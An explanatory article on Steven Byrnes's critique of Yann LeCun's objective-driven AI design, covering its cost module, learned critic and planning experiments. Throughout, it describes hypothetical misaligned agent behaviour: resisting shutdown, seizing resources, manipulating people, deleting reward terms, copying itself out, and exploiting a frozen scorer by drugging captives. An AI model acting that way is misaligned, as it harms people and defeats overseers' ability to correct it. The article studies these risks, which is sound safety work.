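# Steven Byrnes's critique of the safety of Yann LeCun's objective-driven AI architecture

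## LeCun's architecture and the claim that it is safe

Objective-driven AI is Yann LeCun's name for machines that choose their actions by planning. Such a machine predicts the results of each course of action, scores them against built-in objectives, and carries out the course that scores best. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, set out the design in June 2022 while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He has since presented systems of this kind as controllable and safe.

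Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on machines that learn from reward and plan with a model of the world, replied on 8 May 2023 in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He accepted that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if somebody first solves the hard problem of what to write in the part of the machine that fixes its basic drives. Both men take the brain as a guide, and Byrnes remarks that they share many assumptions about what advanced AI will look like. They disagree about whether anyone knows how to write drives that would keep such a machine friendly or obedient.

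### The modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper posted on the reviewing site OpenReview, divides the agent into six modules. (Byrnes shortens the title to APTAMI and uses the abbreviation for the architecture too.)

The perception module estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors. The world model, the most complex module, fills in what the sensors missed and predicts how the state will change, including in response to actions the agent is considering. LeCun wants it to predict an abstract description of the next state that leaves out most of the detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the position of each leaf on the roadside trees. LeCun proposes making these predictions with a type of network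 called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

The cost module takes in a perceived or predicted state and returns one number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort", so higher is worse. The number has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training doesn't change it, and it scores how bad the state is at that moment. The critic is a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns to act from rewards, the intrinsic cost corresponds to the reward function with the sign reversed, and the critic corresponds to the value function.

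The actor generates sequences of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. Short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states along with their intrinsic costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the current task. LeCun calls it "the most mysterious" part of the proposal because he leaves open how it would learn to break a large task into smaller goals.

### One planning cycle

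For familiar tasks the agent can act by reflex, with a policy network that maps the state straight to an action. LeCun calls this Mode 1. Planning is Mode 2, and it begins when perception supplies the starting state s[0]. The actor proposes actions a[0], a[1] and so on, and the world model works out where they would lead, one step at a time:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The cost module scores each predicted state, and the scores add up to a total for the whole plan of T steps:

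F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The actor then revises the actions to lower F. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a slight change in any action would affect F and adjust each action to reduce it. Where the actions are discrete choices, such as left or right at a fork, the actor can instead use search methods like those in chess programs. Prediction, scoring and revision repeat until the actor settles on a plan with a low F. The agent carries out the first action or first few, observes the world again, and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control; LeCun's agent differs in that it learns its world model and part of its cost function.

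The cost of a single state breaks down as follows, with IC for the intrinsic cost and TC ("trainable cost") for the critic:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

Each ICᵢ is one drive, such as avoiding heat, and its weight uᵢ sets how much that drive counts. The critic is a weighted sum of the same form.

Suppose a delivery robot can take either a short corridor past a furnace or a long, cool one. It looks two steps ahead, and its intrinsic cost has two terms, heat with weight 1 and low battery with weight 2. The figures below are invented and already include the weights.

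| Predicted state | Heat | Battery | Critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace corridor, step 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Furnace corridor, step 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Long corridor, step 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Long corridor, step 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The long corridor has the lower intrinsic cost, 6 against 9 for the furnace corridor. But the critic has learned that the robot tends to run short of power after a detour. Adding its estimates brings the totals to 11 for the furnace corridor and 13 for the long one, so the robot goes past the furnace. If the configurator had doubled the weight on heat, the furnace corridor's total would have been 16 and the robot would have taken the long corridor.

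The critic gets its estimates from memory. At each time τ the agent stores the state and its intrinsic cost. Training later retrieves a stored state together with the intrinsic cost from some interval δ afterwards, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error:

(IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

LeCun describes this as the simplest scheme and allows for others. For instance, the critic could predict an average of future costs that gives less weight to distant ones. The agent may have only imagined some of the stored states while planning. In each case, the critic extrapolates from past examples and may make errors. These possible errors are the second thing Byrnes criticizes, after the intrinsic cost.

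### What belongs in the intrinsic cost

LeCun writes that the design of this module "determines the nature of the agent's behavior", and gives examples of what it might contain. For a robot, pain would correspond to excessive force on a limb, for example, or dangerous heat, chemicals or voltage, and hunger to a low battery. Wielding dangerous tools would also raise the cost. A legged robot might find standing up pleasant, to encourage it to walk. Having a visible effect on the world would lower the cost too, as would encountering new situations, which amounts to curiosity and gives the world model more varied material to learn from.

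LeCun also proposes social drives for the agent. It would enjoy interacting with humans, being in their company, receiving their praise and perceiving joy in people nearby. It would find their pain unpleasant, which LeCun likens to empathy in social animals. He gives no formula or code for recognising joy or praise. Byrnes thinks that the social drives as described would probably fail and that hunger, pain and curiosity would work against human control.

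Whatever is on the list, LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may alter the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Without this rule, an agent might find it easier to reduce its discomfort by retraining its measure of discomfort than by acting on the world.

The configurator can still modulate the intrinsic cost by changing the weights uᵢ, so that different drives dominate at different times. LeCun warns that complex modulation could make the basic drives hard to control, including those that serve as "safety guardrails", and he suggests limiting the configurator to simple reweighting. But the formula sets no minimum for the weights, so a configurator could set a guardrail's weight close to zero, leaving the term itself unchanged but with almost no effect.

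### Controllable by design

LeCun argued for the architecture's safety more fully in his talks than in the paper. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a July lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) distinguished two kinds of objective. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and the planner applies them to every state along the predicted path. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

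Large language models, by contrast, write one token (a word or part of one) at a time and, in their pure form, do not search for the answer that best meets an objective. Developers then fine-tune them to improve their behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it towards the ones they prefer.

LeCun has a mathematical objection to relying on this. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of acceptable answers, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the probability is 37% for a hundred tokens and about four in 100,000 for a thousand. The formula assumes that errors are independent, as the 2025 slides acknowledge, and that assumption fails once a model can notice and correct a mistake. In a September 2026 keynote, which Leiphone (雷峰网)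 published as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, LeCun acknowledged that AI writes code and wins mathematical olympiads. This fits badly with his objection, because both tasks take long runs of tokens without a fatal mistake.

His other objection is stronger. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview, he argues that fine-tuning can cover the common questions, but there is always a long tail of prompts that nobody trained for. He was talking about wrong answers, but the point also applies to unsafe ones. At MIT, he sketched an alternative in which a dialogue system would first plan an abstract representation of its answer, minimising a task cost plus guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style. A language model would then put the result into words. LeCun says that such a system would need no RLHF and that minimising the costs "gives guarantees".

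The guarantee depends on the cost module and the world model both being right. A working planner will find a plan with a low computed cost in the states that the world model predicts, but if either module is wrong, that plan can still be bad. In the same lecture, LeCun lists learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve. Guardrails that are terms in a sum are not absolute limits, because a large enough reduction in other terms can outweigh them, as the robot's concern for its battery outweighed the heat of the furnace. An absolute limit would require a different formula or an enormous penalty. In Mode 1, the agent also acts without consulting the world model or the cost, so a guardrail affects a reflex only through the plans that the policy network learned to copy.

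The design does give engineers a place to put a constraint, which a pure language model does not. Byrnes sees a related benefit in keeping the world model and the critic as separate data structures. Even if each is an unreadable mass of numbers, he writes in a comment under his post, people know where it is, what it is for and how it changes.

### How the guarantee could fail

Byrnes classes the architecture as model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from reward or cost and plans with a learned model of the world. LeCun prefers to compare it with optimal control, because the cost is a known function inside the agent, whereas in most reinforcement learning the reward comes from the environment. The choice of label does not affect Byrnes's argument.

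Outer misalignment means that the intrinsic cost scores behaviour differently from what its designers intended. If the delivery robot's only heat sensor is on its back, the intrinsic cost will assign a low cost to walking face-first into a fire. Inner misalignment means that the agent's learned valuation of plans differs from the intrinsic cost that trained it. The robot's critic might overrate the danger of long corridors because the robot had only used them with a worn-out battery, and the robot would then endure the furnace's heat unnecessarily to avoid them.

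Byrnes attributes both problems largely to out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the examples a learned component was trained on. LeCun makes the same kind of complaint about the long tail of prompts, and Byrnes in effect applies it to the learned parts of LeCun's own design.

### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which puts the stake of his new company, AMI (advanced machine intelligence) Labs, at $1.03 billion. LeCun is its executive chairman. AMI Labs says it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". Its agents are meant to plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails" in fields such as industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. In its statement, the company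 does not explain what the guardrails would contain.

The results that LeCun and his colleagues have published are mostly about the world model. DINO-WM, a prototype LeCun presented in his 2025 slides, plans by searching for actions that bring the predicted state close to a target state. Its only objective is to minimize that distance, and it has no drives or guardrails, so its successes don't test the safety claim. On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero released a study, also about capability, in which they argue that a small model with good training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. As for products, Michael Rabbat, who leads world-model work at the company, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its plans, according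 to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article.

LeCun remains confident. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he replied, and blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained them. Those agents were a different kind of system from the one he proposes. But if he is right, they did harm while following their instructions, and an objective-driven planner could do the same if its cost function left out something its designers cared about.

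## The hard-wired cost and what to put in it

LeCun's list of drives doesn't include a drive for power. Byrnes expects a capable agent to seek power anyway, because of an argument called instrumental convergence. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts it, certain subgoals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual examples are that an agent will try to stay in operation, acquire resources, keep its options open and prevent anyone from changing its goals.

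LeCun knew the argument well before he wrote his paper. In 2019 he disputed it in public with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human will switch the robot off first with probability p, but the robot has a button that disables the human. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. The robot therefore presses the button whenever p is above 0, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

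LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms. In Russell's example, a penalty h for disabling the human would lower the value of pressing the button to 1 − h, and the robot would leave the human alone whenever h was greater than p. This works for harms that the designers have thought of and the machine can detect. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such caveats to write them all into an objective.

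LeCun also said that the robot's interest in its own survival disappears once the coffee arrives. That may be true of a task with an end, but the drives in his 2022 design are ongoing. The agent is supposed to minimise its intrinsic cost "over the long run", and its battery keeps running down. An article that LeCun quoted in the debate reports that he told the BBC nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, but three years later he included hunger in his list of drives.

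### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes applies instrumental convergence to three of LeCun's drives. If the code for hunger checks the battery's charge, an agent that realises people might not recharge it has a reason to prevent that, by sweet-talking them or, better still, by gaining the ability to recharge without asking. Pain creates a similar incentive, since people might cause it or fail to relieve it. A curious agent might expect its owners to run out of interesting things for it to do, so it has a reason to secure the freedom to explore without permission.

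Invented figures show when such a plan would be worthwhile. Suppose an empty battery costs the delivery robot 10 units, and there is a 2% chance each day that nobody recharges it. Relying on people then costs an average of 0.2 units a day. Taking control of a charging point costs 5 units once, in effort and risk. A robot that looks ten days ahead will keep relying on people, because that costs only 2 units over the period. A robot that looks a hundred days ahead expects relying on people to cost 20 units, so it takes the charging point. Designers couldn't rely on a short planning window to prevent this, because the critic adds an estimate of the costs beyond it. The robot must also understand that its owners may fail to recharge it, and be able to carry out the plan. A robot that can do neither will respond to hunger just by going back to its dock.

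Whether the robot would resist shutdown depends on the cost assigned to being off, which LeCun doesn't specify. If an inactive machine has no discomfort, shutdown could have the lowest cost of any outcome. If a flat battery still counts as hunger, or if pleasure counts as negative cost, as LeCun suggests it might, the robot has a reason to stay on. The general theory doesn't settle this either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that randomly chosen desires bias an agent towards keeping its options open and its desires unchanged, but not towards preserving itself. Byrnes's examples are stronger than an argument from random desires, because LeCun names the drives and it is easy to see how people could frustrate them.

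### Removing the drives, or treating the machine well

Byrnes argues that the obvious repair, deleting hunger, pain and curiosity from the cost module, could fail because the AI may need curiosity to work at all. LeCun's paper gives this some support, since he writes that training the world model may require drives that push the agent towards situations it still predicts badly. He leaves open how much a machine could learn just by watching.

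*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a recent version of such a drive:

r = e(s, a) − φ(s, a)

Here e is the world model's error in predicting what follows from action a in state s, and φ is an estimate of the error that would remain however long the model trained. The reward r therefore measures how much the model can still learn. It falls towards zero as the model learns to predict its surroundings, and the agent can then get more reward only by finding something new. An agent with this drive would have a reason to seek access to new places whether or not its owners approved. Engineers could perhaps use curiosity in training and remove it before deployment, but this would suit a warehouse robot better than a machine meant to do original research.

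This part of Byrnes's answer doesn't assume a very capable agent, because even a fairly simple one may need curiosity. He adds that removing three drives wouldn't be enough, because useful goals cause the same problem. An agent that wants to design a better solar cell would benefit from money, equipment and freedom from interruption. This second argument does assume a very capable agent, since only one that can make long plans about people and institutions would take over a laboratory to design a solar cell.

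Byrnes also anticipates the reply that humans feel hunger, pain and curiosity and can still be lovely colleagues, so people should just treat their AIs well. He answers that humans also have other motives, such as kindness, friendship and respect for norms. Sociopaths get hungry too, but treating them kindly doesn't reliably make them kind. They may cooperate as long as it benefits them, then turn on the person who helped them when the situation changes.

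An AI's situation changes once it could do better without people, so Byrnes's answer here depends heavily on the AI's capability. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that it predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Even those agents might hold back if their prospects were already very good, or if seeking power had serious downsides. Good treatment improves an agent's prospects, so it could keep one with limited power cooperative for a long time. Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side in 2019, pointed out that a robot that isn't omnipotent takes a considerable risk by attacking people, because they may retaliate. Neither consideration would restrain an agent that could take control with little effort or risk and gain a great deal by it.

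Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. Even if power helps with many goals, Thorstad argues, it doesn't follow that agents would pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Most people could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, because they care about other things as well. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to show that AIs would pursue power that far.

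But Thorstad also grants that designers could easily get a reward badly wrong if they had to formalise and hard-code it, as LeCun's design requires. Part of Thorstad's optimism comes from language models, which understand morality well enough to refuse a harmful reading of a badly worded goal. LeCun's agent might have the same understanding in its world model. But it would still choose the plan with the lowest cost, so this understanding would restrain it only if the cost module gave it weight. The scruples that keep most people from robbing banks would have to come from the agent's social drives.

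### A guess at the social drives

Byrnes objects mainly that nobody knows how to write social drives for the cost module. Even if the social drives worked, they would share the module with selfish ones. He expects such an agent to be torn between the two, as people are, and sees no strong reason why the social drives should win.

LeCun describes the prosocial drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how an engineer would build them. He imagines a robot with a camera and a microphone that flails at random while it records. Crowd workers then score the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions taken from LeCun's wording. A weighted average turns their answers into one number, with a negative weight on the question about pain. Engineers train a network to predict this number from any frame, freeze its weights, and put it in the cost module beside hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes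 calls this network the Prosociality Score Model, and a high score from it lowers the agent's cost.

Now suppose the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips. They become so delirious that they repeatedly thank it for keeping the drips running. The table compares the scores Byrnes thinks the network might assign to this scene with invented scores for an ordinary day at work. Each question has a weight of 1 or −1 to keep the sums simple.

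| Question | Weight | Drugged patients | Day at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with humans? | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Are nearby humans experiencing joy? | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Am I in the company of humans? | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Is a human praising me? | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Is a human in pain? | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 19 |

The drugged patients get the highest possible total, so no real improvement in people's lives could score higher. A more accurate network wouldn't help, because the questions leave out the lack of consent, the loss of freedom and nearly everything else that is wrong with the scene.

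Byrnes offers this as an illustration, not a prediction. He writes that an agent won't necessarily want to bring about a situation just because it would score highly, much as he himself isn't trying to get heroin. Still, he guesses that some failure of this general kind would be "pretty likely". One reader suggested that on some utilitarian views the drugged patients are better off than people are now. Byrnes replied that anyone who wanted that outcome would have no strong reason to expect it from LeCun's design either. The scorer would face an almost endless number of odd cases, and nobody could predict which of them the agent would exploit.

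### Fooling a frozen scorer

Even with better questions, the network trained to answer them would still make errors. It would be trained on whatever frames a flailing robot happened to record, but would then have to score everything the agent encountered or imagined, including things unlike any of those frames. Byrnes considers this out-of-distribution problem especially serious because the agent would search for inputs that fool the network.

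Byrnes imagines an AI that likes watching films of happy people, because they trigger the scorer even though no real people are present. The AI starts making its own films. While trying out settings in iMovie, it finds that certain texture changes make a film extraordinarily pleasing, and it plays the result on a loop. It has found an adversarial example, an input on which a network gives a badly wrong answer. The film is harmless until the AI notices that people might want to turn it off, which gives the AI a reason to stop them.

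LeCun's design would make the search efficient. Researchers often create adversarial examples by calculating how a slight change to each pixel would affect a network's output, then adjusting the pixels accordingly. LeCun's planner adjusts actions in much the same way to lower the predicted cost. The calculation doesn't distinguish between a lower cost that comes from happier people and one that comes from a quirk of the scorer. The planner can use only inputs that its actions could produce and its world model can foresee, which rules out many patterns that a researcher could feed to the network directly, though an agent with video-editing software would be far less limited.

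Freezing the scorer prevents the agent from retraining it, but the agent can still manipulate its inputs. The frozen scorer also keeps every mistake until engineers replace it. They could add the film it misjudged to the training data and install a corrected version, but the agent would then search that version for flaws. Byrnes doubts that patching would work even with a working test case, because when he wrote, nobody knew how to make networks robust against unfamiliar inputs chosen to fool them.

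Another reader asked why the scorer should depend on labels when a network could learn from video what people typically feel. Byrnes answered that a network trained only to predict the next frame can't be queried about feelings, so someone would still have to train it to output that information. He was happy for engineers to start from a pretrained network, as is standard, but said the hard problems were elsewhere.

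### Reading the agent's internal variables

One commenter thought that Byrnes had misread the design, because the intrinsic cost takes in the internal variables that the perception module and the world model use to represent a situation, not raw video. LeCun's paper supports this, since its cost module scores states rather than camera frames. Happy people on a screen might be represented quite differently from happy people in the room, and the film would then not get the same score as the real thing.

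The same arrangement might help with lying. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a post from December 2025, Byrnes warns that penalizing an agent for lying amounts to penalizing it for getting caught, because the reward function can respond only to lies that are detected. A cost module with access to the agent's beliefs could in principle respond to a lie that no human had noticed.

Byrnes had considered this reading but left it out to avoid pursuing every interpretation of the paper. He conceded that it might reduce the scorer's generalisation problem but didn't see why it would remove it, and the critic would still have its own generalisation problem. It could also make labelling much harder. People can judge a frame of video, but an internal state is a long list of numbers that partly reflects how the agent is thinking about what it sees. Byrnes gives the example of someone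 who feels physically good but is psychologically distressed. The right label may depend on which of these the agent is considering, and labellers can't know that until somebody works out what the numbers mean. A penalty on lying would need the same work, since an engineer would have to find the numbers that represent the agent's belief that its statement is false.

The meaning of the numbers can also change, because the world model keeps learning while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. Suppose the fortieth number stands for a smile when engineers freeze the intrinsic cost. A year later, the world model may represent smiles elsewhere and use the fortieth number for something else, but the intrinsic cost will still score it as a smile. Byrnes said he was confused about how LeCun's design was supposed to handle this. Engineers could freeze perception and the world model as well, but then the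 agent could form no new concepts. One commenter proposed letting the higher levels of the world model learn so slowly that they would be practically fixed within each version of the AI. That might work, but the agent would lose much of its ability to learn on the job.

The difficulty might not affect hunger and pain at all, because sensors can measure battery charge or the force on a limb in units that never change. The selfish drives could therefore keep working while the social ones drifted.

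### Byrnes's two claims

In the comments, Byrnes distinguishes the claim that the suggestions in LeCun's paper "will almost definitely lead to AIs that want to kill us" from the claim that nobody has a better proposal that gives strong reason to believe the AI won't want to kill us. He accepts that somebody could improve LeCun's suggestions without meeting that standard, for instance by replacing the phrase about perceiving joy in nearby humans.

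Byrnes's claim about LeCun's suggestions is stronger than his argument supports. He admits that his account of the social drives is a guess at what a few vague phrases mean, and he invites LeCun to correct it. His main example also does not by itself lead to killing. Four of the five questions reward the presence of humans, so an agent that could not fake that presence would have a reason to keep people alive, if only as captives. Concluding that the AI would want people dead requires assuming that it would prefer its films to real people or that its selfish drives would outweigh its social ones, and that it would be powerful enough to act on this.

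A weaker version of the claim holds up well, which is that the paper gives no good reason to expect a capable agent with this design to be kind or obedient. The argument about hunger, pain and curiosity needs no guesswork, because LeCun names all three. The claim may not hold for simpler machines. Meta AI's summary of the design includes a cost for violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints", and an engineer could use a distance sensor to write one that limits a robot arm's speed near people, but nobody has a sensor that detects manipulation or contempt.

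Byrnes claims that nobody, himself included, has a good enough cost function, and he repeated this in December 2025. The claim doesn't depend on what LeCun meant, and a single convincing proposal would refute it. Byrnes has worked on the problem for years, but in the 2023 comments he said that his own proposals met only a much lower standard, that it seemed "at least possible" the AI wouldn't want to kill anyone. He calls LeCun's treatment of the question cursory and flawed, but credits him with having a proposal, which he says most researchers in the field lack.

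LeCun agreed in 2019 that "designing good objectives is hard". He expected engineers to make mistakes and correct them, as they did with early jetliners that lost their wings. Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and that Russell would not. LeCun was confident partly because people can rewrite a machine's objectives directly, which they can't do with one another. But an agent that could foresee the rewrite would have a reason to prevent it, because afterward it would choose plans that score badly by its present costs.

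## The learned critic and world model

Even a perfect intrinsic cost would not by itself determine what LeCun's agent tries to do. The agent must choose a plan before seeing its consequences, so it relies on the world model's predictions and on the critic, which extrapolates from costs the agent has already encountered.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement learning pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton, Byrnes writes that in agents of this family, the learned value function generally determines whether a complicated plan looks good, and the true reward corrects the value function only after the agent has acted. This correction usually comes soon enough, as when a robot overrates a shortcut and learns better the first time it gets stuck. But it comes too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself to an outside computer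 or edit its own reward function.

LeCun's design gives the fixed intrinsic cost more influence than this description suggests, because the planner applies it directly to predicted states. When a robot arm plans its next two seconds, the intrinsic cost may account for most of the evaluation. An agent planning to found a company can't simulate every step through to the outcome, so the critic has to estimate the cost of what the simulation leaves out.

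### The comparison with the brain

Byrnes thinks the human brain works in much the same way. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he revised in January 2026, is about how to make a machine safe if it learns and thinks as the brain does. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In one chapter, *Two subsystems*, he assigns more than 90% of the brain to a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. This subsystem produces useless outputs early in life and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up the rest. It contains the innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

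| LeCun's agent | Byrnes's account of the brain | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic cost | Innate drives in the Steering Subsystem | Scores how things are going |
| Critic | Value function in the Learning Subsystem | Estimates how a plan will score |
| World model and actor | Thought generator in the Learning Subsystem | Imagines plans and their results |

LeCun's modules only partly match Byrnes's subsystems. LeCun likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, but Byrnes puts the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, which makes it more like the critic. LeCun gives this some support when he suggests that fear comes from the critic's anticipation of bad outcomes. The Steering Subsystem can also act by itself, as when a cold person gets goosebumps, whereas LeCun's cost module only produces a score.

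A more important difference is that LeCun's intrinsic cost gets its information from the perception module and the world model, both of which learn. Byrnes argues that the brain could not have evolved to work this way. For example, a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which often means a bird. Its visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to the circuit for running away. Instead, the Steering Subsystem has its own visual processing, in the superior colliculus.

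Byrnes says he would give an AI two sensory systems as well. That would protect the intrinsic cost from changes in what the world model's internal numbers mean. But such separate detectors pick out simple cues, and Byrnes notes that the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to concepts such as debt or popularity.

### When the learned value wins

According to Byrnes, people provide the clearest examples of a learned valuation departing from the innate one. Many people avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their innate reward function would rate the drug as good, but their value function rates taking it as bad, and they act on the value function. Some go further and in effect edit the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. These choices are sensible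 from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written the reward function could no longer use it to predict what the agent would pursue.

In July 2026 Byrnes described how an agent might remove part of its reward function before that part had ever taken effect. If one term of the cost penalises injuring people and the agent has never injured anyone, the critic has been trained only on zeros from that term. In most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, the term therefore has no influence on the agent's current goals. An agent that understood its own workings could foresee that the term might later interfere with those goals, and delete it.

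LeCun's rule forbids anything from altering the intrinsic cost, but engineers would have to enforce it against an agent capable of looking for ways around it. His planner offers some protection, because the intrinsic cost would respond to an injury that the agent only imagined. That protection ends at the planning horizon, beyond which only the critic estimates costs.

A perfectly accurate critic would not remove the danger. In *The technical alignment problem*, another chapter of the series, Byrnes equates such accuracy with inner alignment. He argues that an agent with a flawless critic would find it very attractive to hack its own cost module to always return the lowest possible cost. An agent whose critic misjudged that plan would be inner-misaligned by definition, but designers would prefer it, so accuracy can't be their only aim.

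### How search finds the critic's mistakes

Byrnes adds in his 2023 post that the agent's planning makes the critic's errors matter more. An agent that considers a very wide range of plans will pick out any plan the critic rates unusually highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Such a plan would look to the agent like a clever way to solve every problem at once.

In an illustration with invented numbers, an agent compares 100 familiar plans whose true costs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic's predicted cost for each plan is the true cost plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The agent then adds 100 unfamiliar plans to the comparison. Their true costs also follow this distribution, but the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 5.

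| Plans compared | Average predicted cost of the winner | Average true cost of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 familiar | −3.5 | −1.8 |
| 100 familiar and 100 unfamiliar | −12.8 | −0.5 |

With twice as many options, the agent expects a far better result and gets a worse one. If the critic's errors have standard deviation σ, the average true cost of a plan with a given predicted cost is:

true cost = predicted cost / (1 + σ²)

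Half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is real if the plan is familiar, but only 1/26 is real if it is unfamiliar, as it nearly always is.

The second winner is mediocre but not disastrous, and on average it still beats a random plan. Byrnes's fear also requires that some unfamiliar plans would do great harm and that the critic would fail to detect the harm. This is easier to imagine for an agent that can invent new technology, because it could change the world in ways unlike anything in the critic's experience.

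### Experiments

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lauro Langosco and colleagues, 2022) describes an early demonstration of a misgeneralised goal. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently but often went past it to the end of the level. The reward function was not at fault, since it had always rewarded reaching the coin. The agents had no way to tell "get the coin" from "go right" during training, because both led to the same place.

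Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of training levels made the mistake much rarer, but designers can do this only if they know which coincidence to remove. The CoinRun agents also had no world model and did not plan ahead, so the study does not show a planner exploiting a critic.

Since late 2025, researchers have tested planners much closer to LeCun's. In most of these tests, the cost is the distance between the predicted state and a goal state, so a misleadingly low cost comes from an error in the world model. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, studied planners that revise their actions by the same method as LeCun's 2022 design. On 50 maze problems, the predicted distance to the goal fell as the planner worked, but the actual distance in the simulator did not.

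Agrawal and colleagues tried two repairs. They first retrained the world model on the planner's own action sequences, paired with the outcomes the simulator produced. This raised success in the maze from 68% to 88%, but left it unchanged at 76% on a block-pushing task and at 80% on a task of getting past a wall. The other repair, adversarial training, trains the world model on small changes to states and actions that make its predictions especially bad. This raised success by 16 percentage points on the block and wall tasks and by 34 on a task with a jointed arm. Byrnes doubts that engineers can fix such failures by patching each one they find. The first result supports him, though the second shows that a more general repair can help a good deal.

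A different planner, the cross-entropy method, had seemed robust in that study. It samples many action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and samples again near them. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested it on published world models, including DINO-WM, the prototype that LeCun had presented in his slides. On 148 problems that required getting through a door to the other side of a wall, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling even as the plans failed more often.

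The problem varied across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier round had solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8%. They traced the problem on the wall task to faulty training data, in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The search exploited this discrepancy. Correcting the records raised success to 82%. Replanning also helped. An agent that searched for only ten rounds, acted, looked again and made a second plan solved 88% of the problems.

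Their own fix uses a small network to estimate which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't match. This requires neither corrected data nor retraining the world model. With this check, success on the wall task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar pattern when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. Ten steps of search reduced the actual error from 25.3 to 23.0, but after 90 steps the error was 23.4. Meanwhile the gap between actual and predicted error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. They then had the world model rank sets of eight plans. It picked the best plan 12% of the time among plans from a long search, no better than chance, compared with 27% among action sequences recorded in the training data.

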